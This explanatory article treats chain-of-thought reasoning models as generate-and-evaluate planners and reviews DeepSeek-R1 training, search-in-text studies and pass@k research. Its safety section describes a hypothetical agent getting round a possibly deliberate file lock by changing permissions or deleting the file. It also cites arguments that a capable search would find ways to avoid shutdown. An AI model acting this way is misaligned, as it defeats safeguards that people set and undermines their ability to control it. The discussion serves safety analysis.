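# Chain-of-thought reasoning models as a return to generate-and-evaluate planning

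## Two ways to choose an action: searching through options and acting from training

A reasoning model is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that developers have trained to write out its working at length before it answers or acts. It often lists several possible actions, comments on each and picks one. AI researchers call programs that choose by listing and comparing options planners, and such programs are about as old as the field. Most neural networks instead go directly from a situation to an action, without generating alternatives. Reasoning models are neural networks that have started to produce text that looks like planning, but it is not obvious whether they are planning, or to what extent.

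Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a program that can run commands on a computer, to change the launch date in a file on a company server. The agent tries to save the change, but the save fails because the file is write-protected. A colleague may have locked it so that nobody would change the date without asking, or the lock may be left over from an old backup. The error message doesn't show why the file is locked, and the agent still has to choose what to do next.

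### Generating options and testing them

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, reduced problem solving to a generator that produces candidates and a test that checks whether each one is a solution. The program runs the generator until a candidate passes. In chess, checkmate is easy to recognize, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A chess program therefore has to generate many moves and estimate, roughly and sometimes wrongly, how promising each one is.

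At that point the test has become a score, and the procedure has the general form of generate-and-evaluate planning:

a* = argmax V(s, a), over all a in A

Here s is the situation, A is the option set (the actions under consideration), and V(s, a) is the estimated value of doing a in s. The evaluator is whatever supplies V. The planner chooses a*, the option with the highest estimated value.

For the locked file, suppose A holds four actions and V is just the estimated chance that the file ends up with the new date. The planner predicts the outcome of each action and might assign 0.97 to changing the file's permissions and then saving, 0.95 to deleting the locked file and creating a new one under the same name, 0 to saving the edited text as a copy beside the original, and 0.6 to asking the file's owner, who may be on holiday. It therefore changes the permissions, having considered the lock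 only as the reason ordinary saving fails.

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With B options at each of D steps, there are B to the power D sequences, so ten options and six steps make a million. Newell and Simon's main remedy was to put knowledge into the generator, so that it produced only moves with some promise. Some chess programs of their day grew trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. In the extreme case, such as solving a simple linear equation, a good generator produces the right step every time, so the tree has a single branch and there are no alternatives to compare.

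### Acting from training

An amortized policy is a learned function, written π(a|s), that gives the probability of each action a in situation s. To choose each action, the system runs the function once and picks an action using those probabilities. The optimization happens earlier, during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the function until its outputs score well.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) considers problems in which each context x requires finding the y that minimizes a function f(y; x). An ordinary solver works through the problem afresh for every x. An amortized model learns the mapping from x to the solution during training, and afterwards only has to evaluate it. If x is the state of a robot, y the forces its motors apply, and f the negative of the estimated value of doing y in x, then the amortized model is called a policy in reinforcement learning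 (training by reward). In one example from the tutorial, a trained network handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

Faced with the locked file, a plain policy would do whatever its training made likely after that sort of error message, without comparing options. It would run the permission-changing command if its training data were full of programmers who did so without a second thought, or write to the owner if the data were full of people who did that.

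Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, used this distinction to clarify arguments in AI safety about what future systems would be like. A direct optimizer, in Millidge's terms, computes a good response on the spot. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game program builds a tree of possible moves and replies while it decides on a single move. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action there is, while an amortized optimizer would find the best possible model of the solutions in its training data, which may not include the best action. A chess program that searches therefore needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized player has to be trained on millions of games. Millidge concluded that, for safety, a searcher with enough computation can behave quite unlike anything it did before,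 whereas an amortized system should mostly stay close to what its training contained, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly.

Real systems mix the two methods. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a learned policy suggests moves to search, and a learned value function lets the program evaluate positions without playing every line to the end. DragonGod, writing on LessWrong in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), describes direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum and notes that search can also help train a policy, since its results make good training data. Amos calls models in the middle of that spectrum semi-amortized. They typically start from a guess and improve it over several steps, evaluating the objective f as they go, while a fully amortized model never evaluates f after training.

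Readers of both posts pointed out weak spots, mostly in the comments. One found the equations in Millidge's post confusing and proposed plainer ones, close to the forms above. Another gave what is probably the clearest pair of examples, both using a reward model, a network that scores answers. The first method, rejection sampling, generates many answers at run time, scores them all and keeps the best. The second uses the same scores to train the language model until it produces a good answer in a single attempt. The methods differ only in when they optimize, yet they over-optimize a flawed score in measurably different ways, so the distinction is useful.

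In the thread under DragonGod's summary, someone asked how a language model that always picks its most probable next word differs from a direct optimizer, since both take an argmax. The questioner guessed that a direct optimizer has a simple, unchanging evaluation function. A better answer may be that a word's probability measures how likely training made it to come next, which isn't necessarily an estimate of what will happen if the agent acts. But this answer gets weaker the more the training rewarded good outcomes, and it would fail for a network that had learned to search internally. Millidge thought internal search would be hard to achieve because a network runs through a fixed number of layers without looping. Some commenters thought he was too confident.

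### Language models, chains of thought and agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the network until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) write the training objective as minimizing the sum of −log p(next token | all tokens so far), averaged over the training text. To produce text, the model picks a token, adds it to the end and runs again. In the terms used earlier, the model is an amortized policy whose actions are tokens.

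A chain of thought is the text a language model writes for itself before it answers or acts. It helps because each run of the network does a limited amount of computation, and writing lets the model do more runs before it answers. Xiang and colleagues give the example of evaluating (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but strong models of the time never got it right when they answered immediately. When told to go step by step, models factor and cancel, then reach the answer.

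A reasoning model has had further training. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes this as reinforcement learning with a score that compares the model's answer with the truth, for instance on mathematics problems. A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows what the resulting deliberation looks like. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended it. A reasoning model went through the lines, suggested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and chose coffee. Its stated reasons for rejecting the pencil and the candle are muddled (it wrote that they "seem to fit well"), but its written reasoning contains a set of options and something like an evaluator.

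An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, by code called scaffolding. The scaffolding passes the model's commands to the tools and the results back to the model. The record of these exchanges is called the agent's transcript.

In its chain of thought, an agent that uses a reasoning model might note that the locked file is read-only and consider changing the permissions, replacing the file, or saving a copy. It rejects saving a copy because the request was to update the date. Changing the permissions would work, but someone may have locked the file deliberately, so the agent writes to the owner to ask first. It could just as well have reasoned that the user clearly wants the file changed, and gone ahead without asking.

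Only the policy ran here. The network could have output a command immediately, but it first wrote a list of commands and comments on the list. Each token it wrote became part of the input for the next. A commenter on Millidge's post argued that GPT-4 cannot unroll a long tree of possibilities internally, but that feeding its own words back in lets it do some similar work. Millidge had already suggested in a footnote in 2022, before reasoning models existed, that asking a model for a chain of thought draws out a very basic form of direct optimization. By 2025, Xiang and colleagues argued that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the first reasoning models, behaved in ways consistent with search carried out in the text itself.

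### Why it matters for safety

If a colleague locked the file on purpose, the lock was a safeguard. V counted only success, so the planner that gave 0.97 to changing the permissions scored this workaround, a route that avoids the obstacle, like any other route. The obvious repair is to subtract 1 from any plan that changes permissions. That option now scores −0.03, so the planner instead deletes the file and creates a new one, which scores 0.95 and still changes the date.

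Eliezer Yudkowsky named this pattern on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when a penalty excludes the best plan X, the next best is often a very similar plan that just escapes the penalty. In its example, programmers forbid an AI with the goal of making people happy to administer heroin, so it turns to cocaine, and after they forbid a whole list of drugs, it starts planning research into a new one. The argument applies when the system searches by some criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe everything that resembles X, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. A ban on the centre square holds in tic-tac-toe because one can inspect every square, but a server offers many more ways to alter a file than anyone will think to forbid. For this reason, the entry favours lists of permitted strategies over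 lists of banned ones.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the broader rule that nobody should run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find none, because their safety would then depend on having foreseen everything the search might try. But useful searches contain harmful ones. A capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will by default also cover ways to avoid being switched off, since a machine that is off can't fetch coffee. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* recommends either making the system's aims good enough that the search can safely succeed or not running the search in that domain, with blocking the result only as a fallback.

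A plain policy seems to get the second of these automatically. If its training never made deleting a locked file likely, the option doesn't come up for comparison. This helps, but it depends entirely on the training. A policy that did learn the workaround will carry it out at once, with no step at which it could reject the workaround because of what the lock is for. One commenter on Millidge's post also pointed out that an agent in reinforcement learning gathers its own data by trying things. With enough exploration, the unwanted solutions that a planner would find turn up in the data, and the policy learns those as well. That objection looks strong for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. Another commenter rejected the reassurance more generally, arguing that anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so the description doesn't show that a system is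 benign.

Commenting on Yudkowsky's argument under the entry on unblocked strategies, Paul agreed with the reasoning but thought that systems of the form "maximize this, except for that" were hopeless for so many reasons that sensible people would build something else. The reply traced the disagreement to whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". A planner does this by construction, a plain policy doesn't, and a reasoning model writes text that resembles this process.

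A reasoning model's written deliberation fully restores generate-and-evaluate planning only if the text contains a real set of options, the model's remarks work as an evaluator, and the comparison determines the action rather than merely preceding it. A model could meet some of these requirements and not others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found such a split in eleven open models of up to 27 billion parameters, small by current standards. Longer reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but it hardly helped them work out which situations they could ever reach or which conditions every successful plan must satisfy at some point.

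## How reinforcement learning produces deliberation in text

Developers train a reasoning model without programming a planning procedure into it. They give it problems with checkable answers, let it write freely before answering, and adjust the network to make successful attempts more likely. If proposing an option, testing it and going back for another in the chain of thought tends to lead to right answers, training strengthens that way of writing. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built R1, published its training procedure in detail, which makes R1 the easiest case to follow.

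### The training loop

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only learned to predict text. A short template told it to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between a pair of tags. One training step then goes like this:

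1. The training program picks 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic.
2. The model writes 16 outputs for each question, each with its own chain of thought and answer. It picks its words partly at random, so the 16 differ.
3. A fixed set of rules gives each output a reward. For a mathematics problem the rules compare the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem they run the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to outputs that use the tags correctly.
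4. The algorithm compares each output's reward with the average of its group of 16. It raises the probability of the outputs that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps. The comparison in the last step gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its result is the advantage of output i:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

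Here r_i is the reward of output i, G is the number of outputs in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary.

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0 (ignoring the reward for tags, which all 16 earn). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. On a harder question with only one correct output, that output has an advantage of about +3.87 and the others about −0.26 each, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

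The algorithm multiplies each output's advantage by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one, and adjusts the network to increase the average of these products. To keep the changes small, it ignores gains from pushing the ratio beyond a set limit and subtracts a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network of about the same size to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished output. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Guo and colleagues also chose not to score the reasoning with a learned network, because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks during long training. As a result, nothing in R1-Zero's training evaluates the intermediate steps. If the model compares options before it answers, it must evaluate them itself, in its text or in its activations.

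The advantage applies to the whole output, so training reinforces every token in a successful chain equally, including wrong turns. Suppose that, for the earlier question with 4 successes, the model stopped and rechecked its work in 4 of the 16 chains. Three of these four were right, compared with one of the other twelve. The rechecking chains then have an average advantage of about +1.2, and the others about −0.4. The update makes rechecking more likely, although rechecking isn't part of the reward rules. On a single question this association could be luck, but over thousands of questions chance associations mostly cancel out and real ones remain. Weighing alternatives can become more common in the same way, as can anything else that tends to accompany right answers, whether or not the written steps produced those answers.

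R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of thinking in a conversational, human style before applying reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks. R1's deliberation therefore resembles a person thinking aloud partly because its developers chose that style.

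### What the habit grows from

R1-Zero's training record shows deliberation growing as training went on, though the record is nearly two years old and current models are far stronger. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs got steadily longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length. Both score and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues also report more reflection, more exploration of alternative solutions and a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait". In their best-known example, an intermediate version of the model gets partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", announces an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation.

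The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes these behaviors as developing autonomously, which is true in the sense that no one wrote examples of them for R1-Zero. But the base model's training text probably contained many examples. According to an appendix, that text came from ordinary web pages and e-books and included a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The appendix says this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

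Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much this starting material matters. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning (250 steps of PPO). Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

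To explain the gap, they had another language model look for four habits in the outputs:

- verification, or checking a result against what the problem requires
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed and trying another
- subgoal setting, or picking an intermediate result to aim for
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the numbers

Qwen showed all four behaviors at much higher rates than Llama before reinforcement learning began. Greater size alone didn't remove the difference, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still backtracked little.

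The researchers then taught Llama the habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, trained Llama briefly on these, and ran the same reinforcement learning again. Llama now matched or beat Qwen. When the brief training used chains of the same length filled with placeholder text, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so longer output alone didn't explain the improvement. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Llama also caught up with Qwen after extra training on ordinary mathematical web pages that the researchers had selected for the four habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Training on a control set that lacked the habits helped little.

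This is good causal evidence, although it comes from 3-billion-parameter models and mostly from one game. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in some successful attempts, so it can't reward backtracking in a model that never backtracks. When Llama started with all four habits, training increased verification and backtracking, while subgoals and backward chaining faded. Each of those two survived when the researchers paired it with backtracking alone. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favor other habits.

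A model's written reasoning may not show how it evaluates its options. Midway through training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures. An outcome reward does not encourage a model to write down an evaluation that it can make without writing.

A year earlier, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had deliberately put search into the training text in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They wrote 12 simple search programs for Countdown and recorded 500,000 runs as text, including dead ends. In one run, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The program tries 74 − 44 = 30, finds that 36 − 24 = 12 could come next, explores four other opening moves, and then returns to finish with 30 − 12 = 18. The text records each state, move, return to an earlier state and check against the goal.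 It leaves out the scores the programs used to rank the states, so a model trained on it has to learn on its own which states look promising.

They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these records, and an identical one on only the shortest solution to each of the same puzzles. On puzzles with new numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%, even though only 57% of the recorded searches had succeeded. The model trained on searches was slightly less accurate than the average of the programs it had learned from. But those programs used ordinary code to track the state of the puzzle, while the model did all the arithmetic and bookkeeping in its own text, making about two arithmetic errors per search. It didn't closely copy any single program.

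The researchers then trained the searching model further on the outcomes of its searches. One method, STaR, retrained the model on the searches that had reached the target. Three rounds of this added about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short searches added about 6. Both methods made the searches shorter and more accurate. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of puzzles that the original recorded search had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs could solve.

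So a network that only predicts the next token can carry out a recognizable search in text, with options, backtracking and a test for success. In this case, the network learned to search by imitation, and outcome-based training improved its search.

### One chain of thought, with the search inside

Xiang and colleagues extend this idea to large reasoning models. They fault ordinary training text for showing solutions without the work that led to them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. The proof takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work. The proof begins by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, and it's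 hard to see why without already knowing how the argument ends.

They therefore write the real process behind a hard solution as

q → z_1 → … → z_K → (s_1, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the s's are the steps of the finished solution and a is the answer. The z's are the exploration that textbooks leave out, and Xiang and colleagues call this part the Meta-CoT, short for meta chain of thought. A model that has learned to write the z's, failed attempts included, is searching "in context": all the branches it has tried are in the text in front of it, and it can return to any of them.

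For the large models of the time, Xiang and colleagues' evidence was a close reading of a few transcripts. OpenAI's o1 made abrupt jumps, returned to the same points and repeated steps, much like a written-out Monte Carlo tree search that the researchers had produced with Gemini 1.5. R1 moved more smoothly and assessed itself more often. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to complete an attempt and then start over, which looks more like revision than tree search. The researchers hypothesize that OpenAI included examples of search in o1's training data, but they do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. The resemblance between transcripts is fairly weak evidence for this hypothesis, because a model that had learned to backtrack in some other way would also jump and repeat itself.

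A stronger argument concerns which attempts the reward should cover. Suppose a model may write K attempts at a problem q, S^1 to S^K, each with the earlier ones in view. The reward could be the total score of all the attempts, Σ r(S^j, q), or only the score of the last, r(S^K, q). With the total, every failed attempt lowers the reward, and earlier research had found that models then tend to settle on one safe answer and stop exploring. If only the last attempt is scored, the model can fail at the first K − 1 without losing reward. An outcome reward on a long chain of thought works the same way, since a wrong idea halfway through doesn't lower the reward if the final answer is right.

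A coding experiment by Gehring and colleagues, which Xiang and colleagues discuss, fits this account. A model wrote a program, received the results of some public tests and revised its code. The reward depended only on how the final version did on hidden tests. Reinforcement learning raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on test problems from 27.5% to 40.1%, while supervised training left it at 27.2%.

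Prompting a model to deliberate helps much less than reinforcement learning does. Xiang and colleagues told ordinary models to think, verify and backtrack on mathematics problems. About a quarter of the solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama then included an admission of error or doubt, compared with under 0.5% with plain prompts. Accuracy didn't reliably improve, and solutions in which a model corrected itself were more likely to end in a wrong answer. The researchers suspected that some models were making mistakes on purpose to fit the requested style. A model can evidently write out deliberation without benefiting from it, and outcome-based training is valuable because it favors the kinds of backtracking that help.

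Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that o1 involves no search program. On this account, one model writes a single long chain of thought, which it has learned to do from rewards for correct final answers. Other language models might help in training by pointing out where a failed chain went wrong and suggesting how to continue. Many outsiders in late 2024 assumed instead that o1 explored a tree of reasoning steps, guided by a second model that scored them, and Lambert had earlier proposed something similar.

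Part of the case for a search program rested on a graph from OpenAI, in which o1's accuracy rose with the amount of computation it used per answer. The graph seemed to imply that o1 had a setting that widened the search. Lambert pointed out that one could draw the same graph without such a setting, by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. He had also seen Tulu 3, an open model, begin to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought when its team let outcome-based training run much longer than was useful. Lambert thought the search in o1 took place during training, where reinforcement learning samples many ways of writing and reinforces those that earn reward.

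The two accounts agree that when someone uses o1, it writes a single chain of thought, and no outside program manages the branches. They disagree about how it learned to backtrack. Xiang and colleagues cite Lambert's post as an example of an opinion they find unlikely, noting that ordinary models had already had plenty of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and still rarely backtracked. A reader of Lambert's post suggested a middle route, in which developers run a search during training and stitch the results into one chain that starts with a worse answer and turns to a better one.

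DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, which appeared the same month as the paper by Xiang and colleagues, supports Lambert on one point, that developers don't have to supply examples of search on purpose. Given what was in R1-Zero's base data, the account doesn't settle whether a model could learn to search without ever having read such examples. The Countdown results suggest that this would be much harder. DeepSeek's account also doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1.

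Both sides can be right that o1 searches and that it has no search program, because the model learned its search procedure in training. In the terms of the previous section, training has amortized a method for finding answers, and the model applies that method afresh to each problem. With the write-protected file, training may teach the model to list ways to make the change and compare each with what the user asked for. The options it lists still depend on the particular file, server and request, and it may arrive at an action that appeared nowhere in the training data.

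### Why outcomes teach backtracking

The experiments show that outcome rewards strengthen backtracking, and that training on clean solutions is a poor way to teach it. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove a version of this in a deliberately simple world. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind described above. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation of examples.)

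They model reasoning as a walk through a maze. The start leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K "diamonds", pairs of points joined by L parallel paths, and ends in a dead end. One of the dead ends is the target. Their simplified language model chooses each step based only on the previous step, including its direction, and has no information about which dead end is the target. Before the training they compare, it picks uniformly among the steps available at each point.

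Imitation training shows this model only shortest paths to targets, so it learns to keep going forward with a probability that approaches 1. Because shortest paths contain no backward steps, training doesn't change how the model behaves on the way back from a dead end. Each time it comes back across a diamond, one path leads on toward the fork and L paths lead back toward the dead end, so it continues toward the fork with probability 1/(L + 1). If it turns around, it keeps going forward until it reaches the dead end again. To escape, it has to make the right choice at every diamond in a row, so the expected time to find the target grows in proportion to W × L^K.

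Reinforcement learning lets the model take its own walks, which do run into dead ends. The reward is 1 for reaching the target minus a penalty for each step. Wei and Kim prove that under this reward, the model learns to keep moving in its current direction, whether outward or back. The expected time then grows only in proportion to W × K. In their simulation with W = 15, K = 15 and L = 5, the trained model needed about 900 steps on average. The imitator's expected time includes a factor of L^K, which is about 30 billion for these values.

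The proof has to handle a complication early in training. A walker heading back through the middle of a branch may be returning from a dead end or may have turned around by accident. In the second case going back is a mistake, so training can at first push the backward steps in the wrong direction. This problem ends once the model has learned not to turn around while heading outward.

If an outside program stops the walker from taking the same step in the same direction twice, the imitator's expected time falls to the order of W × K × L, so this simple record-keeping removes nearly all of its disadvantage. A fresh model that imitates the walks of the model trained by reinforcement learning, including the dead ends, also backtracks just as efficiently as that model. Imitation fails here because the original examples leave out dead ends, which Stream of Search also found. Reinforcement learning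 has the advantage of generating these failures itself.

The theorem covers only a limited form of "learning to reason". Every walk in this world eventually reaches the target, so the success part of the reward is always the same and only the length penalty affects what the model learns. R1-Zero had a maximum length instead of a length penalty, and Wei and Kim expect but don't prove that a limit would work similarly. After leaving a dead end, the model also picks a branch at random, possibly the one it just left, rather than judging which looks better. It learns to give up on an option efficiently, which is one part of generate-and-evaluate planning, but the evaluator is still the outside check that stops the walk at the target.

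In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) study a different difficulty, the rarity of good ideas. They model reasoning as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a statement, such as a line of algebra, and the statements form K clusters of up to roughly M each. The chain moves quickly within a cluster through easy steps, such as rearranging an equation. Moving to another cluster takes a hard step, such as seeing that a certain theorem applies, and each of these has a small probability, proportional to ε.

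They assume that each cluster has only a few such exits, that a typical problem needs on the order of K hard steps, and that no part of the network of clusters is especially difficult to reach. The expected time to get from question to answer is then about KM/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The chain spends about 1/M of its time at a statement with an exit and takes the exit with probability about ε, so each crossing needs about M/ε steps, and the chain has to make about K crossings. With M = 100 and ε = 0.0001, one crossing takes around a million steps, nearly all of which are correct but don't help reach the answer.

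The solution is to increase ε, up to a limit. Kim and colleagues add an explicit search for the unlikely steps that lead out of a cluster, because raising the probability of every unlikely step would also boost the many that lead nowhere new. The search starts many random walks from one statement, maps the cluster they cover, and continues until one leaves the mapped area. The step by which it leaves must be one of the hard ones. A separate reward model can then boost those steps whenever the language model reasons, or reinforcement learning can train the language model to take them more often. Finding these steps takes about as long as solving a single problem without this help, and the benefit carries over to every later problem.

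Wei and Kim's model learns from the results of its own walks, as Lambert supposed o1 did. In the Markov-chain model, a separate search runs first and the language model learns from what it finds, which is closer to the training that Xiang and colleagues had in mind for o1. In both models, training only changes the probabilities of steps that the base model could already take.

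## Where the options come from

A classical planner gets its options from a rule, such as "every legal move in this position", and can work through the whole list. A reasoning model has no such list and writes options one at a time, using the same learned probabilities that produce the rest of its text. In the example of the write-protected file, the model might mention four of the thousands of possible commands.

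The probability that it writes the options o_1 to o_k in situation s is

π(o_1 | s) × π(o_2 | s, o_1) × … × π(o_k | s, o_1, …, o_(k−1))

The probability of proposing each option depends on the options already written. The evaluator can only assess options that the policy proposes, so an excellent option with a tiny probability at every point will almost never be evaluated.

### How likely a rare option is to come up

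Suppose that one way to change the date is to save the file from an administrator's account, and that each time the model makes a proposal, it proposes this with probability p. Suppose also that the proposals are independent. A single proposal is something else with probability 1 − p, and all k proposals are something else with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that the option comes up at least once is therefore

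1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, the chance of proposing the option at least once is about 10% for 5 proposals, 51% for 35 and 87% for 100. A model will therefore usually miss the option if it thinks briefly and find it if it thinks for long enough. The formula applies equally to good options, such as a clever proof, and to bad ones.

Within one chain of thought, however, the proposals aren't independent. If p_i is the probability that proposal i is the option, given that none of the earlier ones was, the chance becomes

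1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k)

Dependence between proposals can make an option easier or harder to find. If the model has already written the options that made up 90% of its initial probability, and it avoids repeating itself, its next proposal comes from the remaining 10%. The chance that it proposes the administrator's account then rises from 2% to 0.02/0.10, or 20%. But if the model keeps proposing changes to file permissions after the first five proposals, and p falls to 0.001, the chance that the account appears in 100 proposals in total is only 18%.

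An early assumption can do even more damage. Suppose that half of the model's runs start from the assumption that the lock is left over from a backup, which makes p equal to 0.04. The other half start from the assumption that a colleague set the lock, and in those runs the model never proposes the administrator's account. The average p is still 0.02, but 100 proposals in one run now find the option only 49% of the time, and further proposals in that run cannot raise this above 50%. Ten fresh runs of ten proposals each would find it about 84% of the time.

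Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, measured how much the opening words of reasoning steps affect accuracy. Reasoning models often open a step with a word that sets its direction, such as "wait", "so" or "alternatively", without comparing it with other openings. When a larger model chose only the first token of each step, which made up 2.9% of the output, a smaller model's average accuracy rose by 6.2%. The researchers also tried picking the opening words at random from a short list. On one set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.3% with random openings and 45.0% with its own. Most of the random patterns of reasoning were worse than the model's own, but a few were both shorter and more accurate, so the model was missing some good routes.

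### Whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the reachable set

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in principle it could reach any solution with enough attempts. Researchers therefore ask what a model can reach in a realistic number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is now the chance that one complete attempt succeeds. The formula holds exactly here because the attempts are independent.

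In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how well base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning solved mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

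In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the same 23. (The overlap wasn't always perfect. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.)

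Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's lead, even though hundreds of attempts give a model hundreds of chances to guess a number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, but left them unable to find some of the rarer ones. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's reasoning, raised pass@k at every k.

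Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while narrowing the range of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves two problems with probabilities 0.3 and 0.01, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from about 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. The first problem was already nearly certain to be solved in 256 attempts, while the second drops from 92% to 2.5%. GRPO does little to prevent this. For a problem with p = 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups, while its updates on other problems keep changing the network.

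Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL, for longer. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged training expands the boundary and keeps the trained model ahead.

Later tests of ProRL give this claim only modest support. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects high-school competition problems that common base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. ProRL's base model had failed 115 of them. An earlier version of ProRL solved 9 of these in 1,024 attempts, and a version with more training solved 11. A 7-billion-parameter model whose training encouraged more exploration did better, solving 21 of 99. Two models distilled from a stronger one solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their own base models had failed. Some of the small gains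 could be luck. An unchanged model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024.

The evidence for narrowing is also weaker than it first appeared. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, reexamined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. In a crossover, the trained model starts ahead of the base model but falls behind as more answers are sampled. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one model showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result didn't survive a correction for testing many models. The length limits also distort the comparison, because base models give wordier answers that are cut off more often.

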